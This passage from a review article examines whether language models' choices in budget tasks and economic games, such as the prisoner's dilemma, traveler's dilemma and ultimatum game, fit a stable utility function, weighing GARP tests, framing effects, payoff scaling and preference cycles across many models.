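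Another method is to ask the player how likely the other is to cooperate. Experimenters often pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model has no obvious use for the money. Asking people for a forecast can also change how they then play. To avoid this, Yamin and colleagues ask a model for its belief and its decision in separate conversations. They then check whether the stated belief could be the one the model acted on, without assuming a particular utility function. Once the analyst knows the stated belief, knowing the decision as well should not help predict the truth, and decisions should shift systematically as the belief changes. Both checks are necessary, because a model that stated random beliefs and acted at random would pass the first.

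Yamin and colleagues applied this to diagnosis tasks in four medical settings. The models' decisions revealed information that their stated beliefs left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The same checks could work in a game, with the opponent's move in place of the diagnosis. They would need to keep Yamin and colleagues' restriction that utility may depend on the action and the true state but not on the text of the case, because a utility that varied with the text could account for any behavior.

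The simplest solution is to remove the opponent's decision. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other takes what it is given, as in Andreoni and Miller's experiment. Researchers can then apply GARP without assuming anything about equilibrium. But some motives affect a player's choices only when the opponent can choose too. The reciprocator who failed Sprumont's test would have no cooperation to reward in a dictator game, and might look entirely selfish.

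## The view that models choose as if they maximize a stable utility function

Several research groups argue that language models' choices fit a utility function reasonably well, often better than people's choices do. On this view, a model that cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is maximizing a utility function that gives weight to the other player's points, rather than making a mistake. An economist who knows that function can predict what the model will do when the payoffs change.

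Holders of the view also explain where the preferences could come from. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation*, point out that human choices enter at every stage of training. A model learns first from text that people wrote, then from contractors' sample answers, and then from contractors' rankings of its own answers. In learning to imitate this material, it may also have learned the trade-offs people make.

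### Budget choices more consistent than people's

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first GARP test on a language model. They told GPT-3.5 Turbo to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at prices that changed from task to task. The test had four versions, each with a different pair of goods: two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to the model and to a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times and also gave the tasks to a representative sample of Americans.

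The table shows the average CCEI, where 1 means that the choices satisfy GARP. The last two columns come from versions that presented the choices differently.

| Domain | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, list of eleven bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk** | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| **Time** | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| **Giving** | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
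| **Food** | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original version, between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain had no GARP violations, while 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The model also bought less of whatever became more expensive, and did so more reliably than people. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought was −0.95 or stronger in every domain, compared with −0.67 to −0.83 for people. The model therefore did not pass by habit, for example by spending everything on the same good every time, which would also satisfy GARP.

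Chen and colleagues then estimated utility functions from the choices. In the giving task, the model's function puts nearly equal weight on the two payoffs. When prices are equal, the fitted functions imply that the model keeps about 52 percent of the points and that people keep about 82 percent. If a point for the model costs twice as much as a point for the stranger, the function implies that the model will take about 26 points for every 100 it gives. Holders of the view want this kind of prediction because it follows from a fitted function and applies to prices that the model has never seen.

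The results also held under some changes to the set-up. Chen and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, from 0 to 0.5 and 1. Up to a tenth of the answers became unusable, but the consistency of the rest hardly changed. Telling the model that it was a woman or a man, a young child or an elderly person, or someone with little or much schooling did not change the scores or the estimated preferences. This may not hold for every persona, since Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which expert roles such as "economist" substantially lowered GARP compliance.

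Rewording the prices had a much larger effect. The original prompt gave the number of units that one point would buy. When Chen and colleagues instead gave the number of points that one unit would cost, the budgets stayed the same, but the average CCEI in the giving task fell to 0.70. The model now tended to buy slightly more of whichever kind of payment was more expensive, like player A in the twelve-token example. Scores also fell when the model had to pick from a list of eleven bundles instead of naming its own amounts. These changes made people less consistent too, but their scores fell by a smaller amount.

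Chen and colleagues suspect that in an unfamiliar format, the model defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for the reworded prices and "all or nothing" for the list. A defender of the view could reply that the model misunderstood the prices, and that choices based on a misunderstanding are not evidence about preferences. Experimenters discard data from confused human subjects for the same reason. But the defender needs evidence of confusion besides the inconsistent choices, because otherwise any failure could be explained away as confusion.

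GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. The design was also simple because it used only two goods. With two goods, any inconsistent set of choices includes two that contradict each other, so the model never had the harder task of avoiding longer cycles.

### A utility function recovered inside a game

The giving task has no opponent. Bauer and colleagues tried to find a utility function that would explain moves in a two-player game, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 5.

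Bauer and colleagues ran one prompt 200 times each on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the summer of 2023. The prompt described the opponent as a human and did not tell the model what to aim for. In each run, the model had to give five answers: its move if it went first, its reply to a defection, its reply to cooperation, and the probability that a person would cooperate after each of its two possible first moves. They compared the answers with those of 96 people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment.

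This design separates preferences from beliefs. The second player already knows what the other did, so its reply depends only on how it ranks the outcomes. Bauer and colleagues interpreted the replies using a utility function that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2002. A player that gets at least as much as the other has utility

(1 − *ρ*) × own payoff + *ρ* × other's payoff,

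and a player that gets less has utility

(1 − *σ*) × own payoff + *σ* × other's payoff.

A player that is ahead or level puts weight *ρ* on the other player's payoff, and one that is behind puts weight *σ* on it. Bauer and colleagues assumed that neither weight is negative, that *σ* is at most one half, and that *σ* is no larger than *ρ*.

If the other player has cooperated, cooperating is worth 30. Defecting gives the player 50 and the other 5, which is worth 50 − 45*ρ*, so the player cooperates if *ρ* is at least 4/9. If the other has defected, cooperating gives the player 5 and the other 50, which is worth 5 + 45*σ*. Defecting is worth 10, so the player cooperates if *σ* is at least 1/9. The player's two replies therefore give a range for each weight.

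| Replies as second player | What they reveal | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | *ρ* ≥ 4/9, *σ* ≥ 1/9 | 35.5% | 64% | 9% |
| **Copies the first player** | *ρ* ≥ 4/9, *σ* < 1/9 | 29.5% | 29% | 38% |
| **Does the opposite** | *ρ* < 4/9, *σ* ≥ 1/9 | 34% | 4.5% | 6% |
| **Always defects** | *ρ* < 4/9, *σ* < 1/9 | 1% | 2.5% | 47% |

The first player does need beliefs. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other cooperating after it cooperates, and *q* the probability it assigns to the other cooperating after it defects. Cooperating first is then optimal if

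30*p* + (5 + 45*σ*)(1 − *p*) ≥ (50 − 45*ρ*)*q* + 10(1 − *q*).

A player that copies the other's move might state beliefs of *p* = 0.62 and *q* = 0.57, which are close to GPT-4's averages for this type. If it gives no weight to the other's payoff when it is behind (*σ* = 0), cooperating first is worth 30 × 0.62 + 5 × 0.38 = 20.5. A selfish player with these beliefs would defect, because defecting would be worth 50 × 0.57 + 10 × 0.43 = 32.8. But the copying player's replies imply that its *ρ* is at least 4/9. If *ρ* is 2/3, it values the outcome with payoffs of 50 and 5 at only 20, so defecting is worth 20 × 0.57 + 10 × 0.43 = 15.7. Cooperating first is then optimal, and one utility function fits all three moves and both beliefs.

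Bauer and colleagues found such a fit for 84.5 percent of the GPT-3.5 runs, 97 percent of the GPT-4 runs and 79.2 percent of the people. Pure self-interest explained the answers of 26 percent of the people but only 0.5 percent of the GPT-3.5 runs and 2.5 percent of the GPT-4 runs. The researchers concluded that GPT's cooperation is goal-directed, and that GPT-4's behavior is more consistently goal-directed than people's.

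### How many answers could have failed?

These percentages look less impressive because the same example gives a different result with another value of *ρ*. If *ρ* is 4/9, defecting first is worth 30 × 0.57 + 10 × 0.43 = 21.4, which is more than the 20.5 from cooperating. Cooperating first becomes the better choice once *ρ* exceeds about 0.48. Both the original value of *ρ* and 4/9 are compatible with copying the other's move, so this player could have made either first move and still counted as rational.

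Bauer and colleagues allowed for both possibilities. They sorted the runs into eight groups by first move and replies, and for each group they chose the weights that made as many of the first moves as possible optimal. In two of the groups, almost no run could fail this test. For a player that always cooperates, setting *ρ* = 1 and *σ* = 1/9 makes cooperating first worth 10 + 20*p*, which is never less than 10, and defecting worth 10 − 5*q*, which is never more than 10. Cooperating is therefore optimal whatever the player believes. The same holds for a player that cooperates first and copies the other's move, unless it considers the other's cooperation practically impossible.

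These two groups contain 169 of GPT-4's 200 runs and 40 of the 96 people. Among the remaining cases, 81 percent of GPT-4's runs passed (25 of 31), as did about the same share of GPT-3.5's and 64 percent of the people. Bauer and colleagues also generated 200 sets of random answers, of which 72.5 percent passed. About a quarter of random answers should fall into the two easy groups, which implies that roughly 63 percent of the others passed. So the models did better than chance in the cases where they could fail, but by much less than the 97 percent figure suggests. The people did about as well as random answers.

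A run can also pass because of strange beliefs, since the test requires only that a player act sensibly on its beliefs, however wrong they are. GPT-3.5 usually defected when it moved first, even in the runs where it always cooperated as the second player. For a player that always cooperates when moving second, defecting first is optimal only if it believes the other player is at least as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation. GPT-3.5 often stated this belief. On average, it put the chance that a person would cooperate at 69 percent after a defection and 59 percent after cooperation, while the real figures were 16 and 47 percent.

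### Five answers from one prompt

A more basic problem is that all five answers in a run came from a single prompt. A language model writes in response to the text before it, including its own. The model answered the questions about beliefs last, so it could have produced probabilities that suited the moves it had already made. A good fit would then show that the model can continue a text consistently, not that a belief and a preference had produced the first move.

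When GPT-4 gave a higher probability that a person would return its cooperation, it was also more likely to cooperate first, by about 9 percentage points for every 10-point increase in that probability. People showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and GPT-3.5 showed no clear relationship between its stated beliefs and its moves. GPT-4's pattern could mean either that it acted on its beliefs or that it adjusted its stated beliefs to fit its moves. Asking for the beliefs and the moves in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did in their medical tasks, would remove this ambiguity.

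Another weakness was that the prompt always called defection "action A" and cooperation "action B". Many models favor particular labels or positions, so some of the cooperation may have reflected a preference for the letter B. Swapping the labels in half the runs would have tested this.

Someone who holds this view could answer that people also remember their earlier answers, and that an agent usually plays a game within one conversation, so consistency within a conversation is what matters in practice. This is reasonable, but it gives up part of the claim that the preferences are stable. When GPT-3.5 received the same prompt 200 times, its replies split almost equally between always cooperating, copying the other player and doing the opposite. No single pair of weights produces all three. The human sample also varied, but it included 96 different people. If each run counts as a separate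 player, Bauer and colleagues found a population of mostly consistent players, but if the model is the player, its preferences changed from run to run. GPT-4 was steadier, though its replies still varied between always cooperating and copying.

The result did carry over to a later model. In *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo play a sequential prisoner's dilemma and again found that it cooperated more than people do and overestimated how much they would cooperate. The same kind of preference for fairness and efficiency could explain its decisions.

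### Coherence and model size

The view would be stronger if preferences became steadier as models improved, because the failures of 2023 would then look temporary. Roberts, Moore and Fisher (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Learn Human-Like Strategic Preferences?*, tested this on nineteen openly available models. They described three options worth 5, 10 and 20 points and measured the probability each model assigned to the word "best" or "worst" after an option's name. Larger models tended to favor the options with more points, while smaller ones were more influenced by the options' names.

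Only four models, Solar, Mistral, Gemma and Llama-2, ranked the options by points with both words. Roberts and colleagues then made fifty altered copies of each model by switching off random parts of its network. Solar and Mistral kept their preferences in most copies, but those of Gemma and Llama-2 were brittle. Keeping a preference in altered copies is a different kind of stability from keeping it when the wording changes. The idea is that a preference that depends on a few parts of the network is more likely to disappear in an untested situation.

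Solar and Mistral also responded to the stakes in ways that resemble human behavior. They favored cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma about sharing an air conditioner but leaned toward self-interest when the story was about a life-support system. This result is hard to interpret because the models may have reacted to the life-support system itself rather than to the size of the payoffs.

A second game avoids that problem. In the traveler's dilemma, two travelers each claim between 2 and 100 dollars for a lost item. Both receive the lower claim, but the traveler who claimed less gets a bonus and the other pays an equal penalty. Each traveler does best by claiming just under the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 2, whatever the penalty. With a penalty of 2 dollars, Solar and Mistral were indifferent between claiming 99 and 100. With a penalty of 20, they leaned toward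 99. People also make lower claims when the penalty is larger. One would expect this shift from players that take the size of a loss into account, although Roberts and colleagues compared only claims of 99 and 100.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made a much bolder claim, that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, asked repeatedly and pooled the answers. Then they gave every outcome an average utility *m* and a spread *s*, so that the model should prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability

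Φ((*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single pair of numbers for each outcome has to account for its comparisons with all the others. The fit improved with the capability of the model, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by its score on a broad exam. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle. Answers based on coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of them.

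Other results in the study bear more directly on games, where players often weigh uncertain outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its possible results. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, even when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning.

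They also found that simple statistical models could predict an outcome's utility from the activity inside the network, and that these predictions were more accurate for larger language models. This suggests that something like a utility exists inside the network, which is a stronger claim than that models choose as if they had one. But accurate prediction doesn't show that the network uses this information when it chooses. To test whether models act on their utilities, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time and a lower-ranked option in the remaining cases.

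Later studies have built on the method, including *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which examines models' preferences about education. One objection is that the answers concern imaginary outcomes and have no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues themselves call them stated rather than revealed preferences. It is unclear how much this matters for a language model, since it can't spend the points it earns in other experiments either.

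A more serious objection is that pooling the two orders can make an order effect look like indifference. Suppose a model always picks whichever of two outcomes comes first. After pooling, it chooses each outcome half of the time and looks indifferent, although its answer reversed completely when the order changed. Pooling is a sensible way to remove the effect of order, but the resulting utility function describes the model's average behavior across presentations, while an agent in a game sees only one presentation. Wasson and colleagues showed with moral scenes that an average ranking can be orderly and still match none of the rankings that went into it.

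Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a version of GARP to test individual sequences of choices rather than averaged choices. Seror asked 39 models to rate their agreement with five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, a model picked one of 100 possible sets of ratings. The sets were constrained like a budget, so moving toward one answer meant giving up something on the others. Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated players that picked at random from the same lists.

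Seven models scored higher than at least 95 percent of the random players, and two of these scored higher than 99 percent. If all 39 models had chosen at random, about two would have passed the 95 percent threshold, so the result is probably not luck. Seror emphasizes that every major provider had at least one model that passed. But 32 models did not pass, and one of the seven that passed had a CCEI of only 0.33. Seror cautions that the scores may understate consistency, because the list often lacked the answer a model would have preferred.

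The results also don't follow model size closely. The very small Llama 3.2 1B passed, while the far larger Mistral Large did not. When Llama 3.2 1B could answer freely, it strongly disagreed with all five statements, but the utility function fitted to its choices put its ideal answers near the middle of the scale. Seror takes this gap as a possible sign that some models censor their direct answers. If so, choices between constrained options reveal what a direct question would miss, which is the main reason for using revealed preference.

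### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports more recent tests of twelve models available in June 2026, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The models chose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation as its measure of risk. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and lower risk, every model consistently favored it. When two comparisons implied a third, eleven of the models followed the implied ranking at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 percent of the time.

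All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. The study fitted a utility function equal to the expected return minus *b* times the sum of the squared return and the squared standard deviation, with both in percent, so a larger *b* means more aversion to risk. For example, a model might choose between a return of 8 percent with a standard deviation of 20 and a return of 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. The riskier portfolio returns 4 points more, but its sum of squares is 580 higher (1,044 against 464), so it has the higher utility only if *b* is below 4/580, or about 0.007. The estimate for Claude 4.6 Sonnet is 0.005, so it should usually take the riskier portfolio, while Ministral 3, with an estimate of 0.011, should usually take the safer one. Each model appears to have its own risk preference, which a simple function describes fairly well.

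The models did much worse when something irrelevant changed. When options A and B were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would pick each half of the time, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always picked the same position. This bias doesn't affect the outcome when the portfolios are identical, and the study canceled it out elsewhere by averaging over both orders. The effect of adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, is harder to dismiss. It should not change the choice between the original two, but GPT-4o's average score on this check corresponds to a change in the odds between them by a factor of more than five, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet's to a factor of about three.

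These models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the results describe their default preferences. A model usually preferred the same portfolio of a pair when the menu changed, but the strength of its preference shifted. A stable order would not be enough to predict the first move in Bauer and colleagues' game. The player with beliefs of 62 and 57 percent would change that move if its *ρ* rose from 0.45 to 0.50.

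## The view that no stable utility function lies behind the moves

Some researchers doubt that language models have a stable ranking of outcomes. On this view, a model's move continues the text of its prompt. The payoffs are part of that text and often influence the move, but so do the story, the order of the options and the format of the numbers. A utility function fitted to one set of prompts may therefore fail on another. The basic reason, according to Wasson and colleagues, is that developers train most language models to predict a probable next token, an objective that does not require a model to weigh the values at stake.

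Experimenters can test this view by changing the text of a game but not its outcomes. A player who maximizes a utility function over outcomes should play the same way in both versions.

### One game in several stories

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They combined four games with five stories: a summit between two national leaders, a meeting between two chief executives, an environmental conference, a talk between colleagues who want the same promotion, and a chat between friends. Each model played each of the twenty combinations 300 times. The games use the same four payoff values but assign them to different outcomes. The table shows a player's own payoffs, taken from *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), which recalculates published results for these games.

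| Game | Both cooperate | Player cooperates alone | Player defects alone | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| **Snowdrift** | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| **Stag hunt** | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| **Prisoner's delight** | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The five stories predicted GPT-3.5's moves better than any of the games did, and it often played different games the same way when the story was the same. It sometimes defected even in the prisoner's delight, where defecting loses points whatever the other player does. GPT-4 mostly followed the payoffs, cooperating in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defecting in the other two games. Llama 2 responded to both the story and the payoffs.

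Lorè and Heydari criticize GPT-4 for sorting four different games into two groups, but a selfish maximizer could do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In snowdrift, the expected payoff is 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from defecting and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from cooperating, so defecting is better whenever *p* is above one sixth. In the stag hunt, cooperating is better above the same threshold. A selfish player who believes *p* is above one sixth would therefore produce GPT-4's pattern.

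The chat between friends is harder to explain. It raised cooperation in all three models, including GPT-4. *Same Game, Different Story* conservatively estimates the average difference in cooperation between the chat and the business meeting at 31 percentage points across the three models and four games.

These models are old, and five handwritten stories are a small sample. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) had a language model write about 6,000 stories based on the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The stories varied the topic, the relationship between the players and whether the setting was real or imaginary. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72 percent of the time, with neutral parties 61 percent and with enemies 44 percent. For Llama 3.3 the figures were 54, 49 and 40 percent. The topic had a larger effect than the relationship on some models. Llama 3.3 cooperated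 75 percent of the time in stories about 21st-century global politics and 26 percent in stories about sport. The figures were 74 and 44 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 70 and 50 percent for GPT-4o.

Some combinations of story features had effects that do not show up in the averages. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98 percent of the time in real settings and 37 percent in imaginary ones. Other topics showed the opposite pattern, so the setting made no difference to GPT-4o's average across all stories. A simple statistical model given only the topic, the relationship, the setting and the order of the options correctly predicted 70 to 74 percent of each model's decisions. The moves were fairly regular, but they varied with features that are not in the payoff table.

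A weakness of this design is that the stories never state the payoffs. In one example, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan terms, and the outcomes include "a short-term reputation boost" and "a strained partnership". A model could rank these outcomes differently from the intended payoffs, so some of the variation may come from a stable ranking applied to different outcomes. But that wouldn't explain the effect of the labels. Robinson and Burden showed every story twice, with the letters A and B swapped between the two options. The swap changed the decision in 15 percent of cases for Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in 21 percent for GPT-4o.

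*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each model played against itself. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the share of games that ended in mutual cooperation ranged from 2 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. When numerical payoffs were added to the same stories, the share of games that ended with the highest combined payoff fell by an average of 10.6 points in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (another name for snowdrift). That share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and rose for Grok. When the prompt contained only the payoffs, models reached the Nash equilibrium in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

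The last result is weaker evidence of unstable preferences than its size suggests, because removing the story also removes people from the outcome. A player that cares about the civilians in a weapons race has no reason to cooperate once the civilians are gone, so it can stop cooperating without any change in how it ranks outcomes. The smaller shift is better evidence because adding numbers to a complete story removes nothing. Even then, the numbers may specify how bad each outcome is, which the story had left vague.

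A rewording with no new information avoids this problem. The prompts in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) state, as a percentage, how similar the two players are. Being 80 percent similar is the same as being 20 percent different. When the prompts stated the difference instead, the Gemini and GPT models behaved much as before and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma stopped cooperating unless the stated difference was zero.

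### People and the name of the game

People respond to wording too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street game" or the "community game", and students cooperated much more under the second name. Predictions based on the students' reputations failed to separate cooperators from defectors. This similarity between models and people doesn't show that models have a fixed utility function over payoffs, because the experiment casts doubt on whether people have one.

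A stronger reply is that a name can change what a player expects the other to do. The inequality-averse player described at the start, for example, has a utility equal to its own payoff minus the gap between the two payoffs. In Lorè and Heydari's prisoner's dilemma, its utility is 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting on a cooperator and −6 for cooperating with a defector. It cooperates if *p*, the probability that the other player cooperates, is at least three quarters. If it is confident that a friend will cooperate but doubts that a rival executive will, it cooperates with the friend and defects on the executive, even though its utility function is the same.

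This explanation doesn't work for every kind of social preference. Consider a player whose utility is its own payoff plus *a* times the other player's. In the same game, this player cooperates when *a* is at least (1 + 4*p*)/(7 − 4*p*), which rises with *p*. It could therefore cooperate with the friend and defect on the executive only if it thought the friend was no more likely to cooperate than the executive.

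Robinson and Burden cite a 2020 experiment by Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz that supports the view that framing affects people's choices by changing what they expect the other player to do. The experiment found framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game, where the other player has no move to predict. An experimenter could run the same check on a model by keeping the framing and telling the model what the other player has already done.

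### Payoffs in different units

Multiplying every payoff by ten gives a player no new information about its opponent. If utility is linear in payoffs, it also leaves every choice unchanged. An action's expected utility is then the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number *λ* multiplies every action's expected utility by *λ*, so the best action stays the best. The same is true for the altruistic and inequality-averse players, because the other player's payoffs and the gap between the two players' payoffs grow by the same factor.

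The test is weaker if utility is curved. Suppose a safe action gives 4 points, while a risky one gives 10 if the other player cooperates and 0 otherwise, and the other player has a 50% chance of cooperating. The table compares three utility functions before and after dividing every payoff by ten.

| Utility of *x* points | Original payoffs: safe, risky | Payoffs divided by ten: safe, risky | Choice |
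|---|---|---|---|
| ***x*** | 4, 5 | 0.4, 0.5 | Risky both times |
| **√*x*** | 2, 1.58 | 0.63, 0.5 | Safe both times |
| **1 − exp(−*x*/10)** | 0.330, 0.316 | 0.039, 0.048 | Safe, then risky |

The third player changes its choice without being inconsistent. The second player keeps the same choice because rescaling the payoffs multiplies all of its utilities by the same number, even though its utility function is curved. Curvature also makes no difference to what a selfish player chooses in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

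*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt describes a criminal interrogation and gives the model the goal of minimizing its total penalty. Each player gets a penalty of 6 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten different numbers, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each player to be either cooperative or selfish. Each of five models played 2,000 games against itself.

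| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Pattern as penalties grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% | Dips below the original scale, then recovers |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% | Rises, then levels off |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% | Stays high throughout |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% | Falls slightly |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% | Moves from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating |

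When Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random, differences this large almost never appeared. Averaging across the models would have hidden most of the effect, because cooperation rates tended to move in opposite directions in six of the ten pairs of models. The average rate varied by only 15 points, compared with 64 for Grok.

A curved utility function could explain this only if it had an unusual shape. Most smooth curves are nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so invariance should hold best when the penalties are tiny. Yet the largest changes came at the low end of the scale, where all the penalties lie between 0 and 10. Random logit errors don't fit easily either, because they make a player more erratic as the stakes shrink, whereas Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes.

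Han and colleagues point out that the interrogation story stays the same as the penalties grow. A model might, for example, have a fixed dislike of betraying an accomplice, which in a single round would outweigh a small penalty but not a large one. Cooperation should then fall as the penalties grow. Qwen fits that pattern, but GPT and Grok do the opposite. The notation might also affect the models' choices, because penalties below 1 are rare in text and models break them into different tokens. An experimenter could test this by stating the same amounts in cents and in dollars.

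The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. Within each model, it was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and for four of the five models it was largest in English. The comparison between languages is flawed because the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the model to maximize a reward. This flaw doesn't affect the comparison between scales within a language, where the wording stayed the same.

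*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that its models' cooperation rates were robust to changes in payoff size. In one variation, each player received 3 or 7 extra points whenever the other cooperated. A selfish player who thinks its move doesn't affect the other's should ignore this bonus. But the prompts describe the other player as similar to the model. If the model expects the other player to match its move with probability *s*, a bonus of 3 points adds 3(2*s* − 1) to the advantage of cooperating. A player that weighs points and expects a match should therefore become more willing to cooperate. Unchanged cooperation could come from a player far from the threshold at which it would switch moves, or from a rule such as "cooperate with similar players", which doesn't depend on the points.

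### Larger stakes and the threat of rejection

People also react to the size of the stakes. In a 2011 experiment in India, Andersen and colleagues used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum and both get nothing if the responder rejects it. Proposers offered a smaller share as the sum grew from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, repeated the experiment with ten models and added a sum of 200,000 rupees. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew. The shares offered by the other models moved up and down or stayed about the same.

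Polachek and colleagues also had the models play the dictator game, and those results are harder to reconcile with any utility function over payoffs. Five of the ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave away more as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game. A model that gives away 30 percent as dictator shows that it likes this division at least as much as giving 20 percent. It then has no reason to offer only 20 percent in the ultimatum game, as long as it prefers the 30 percent division to both sides getting nothing and expects the lower offer to be rejected at least as often.

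The evidence is not conclusive, because the results are averages over many separate answers and the two prompts used different words for the second player. Still, a player that took the threat of rejection into account should have moved in the other direction. The other five models did, and DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning addresses how little it can offer without being rejected.

### Cycles in pairwise choices

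Transitivity is a more basic requirement, and people meet it fairly well. Wasson and colleagues note that researchers have found human choices, including moral ones, to be transitive after suitable allowance for randomness. Human framing effects are therefore not a good reason to dismiss cycles in a model's choices.

Models differ greatly in how consistent their choices are. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. GPT-4o's judgments violated transitivity 4.7 percent of the time, Llama-4's 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5's 15.3 percent. Wasson and colleagues found a similar spread using moral scenes. GPT-5.2 produced six of the eight sets of answers that met the study's strict definition of a single ranking, while Gemini and DeepSeek produced none.

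Random errors can produce an occasional cycle even when a model has one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tests whether such errors are enough to explain models' inconsistent choices. If the noise is equally large for every item, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The study had seven open models compare jokes, people in driverless-car dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly all cases, the models violated this rule by more than this kind of noise could explain. Significant violations remained when the study looked at one wording and one order at a time.

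For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The study's proposed explanation is that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses a different one each time. Such a mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's answers to the driving dilemmas, but its answers about the jokes required about three.

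This interpretation needs caution, because extra rankings can reflect poor knowledge instead of competing values. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five rankings for city populations, where only one order is correct. The test also assumes equal noise across outcomes. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used gives each outcome its own spread, which can break the test's condition without any cycle. If C's utility is very noisy, for example, a model may pick A over B almost always and A over C only slightly more than half the time. Unequal noise of this kind can't explain a true cycle like GPT-OSS's, however. Better prediction also doesn't mean that a mixture of rankings fits, and most of the answer sets that Wasson and colleagues collected fit no such mixture.

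### Models that reason before answering

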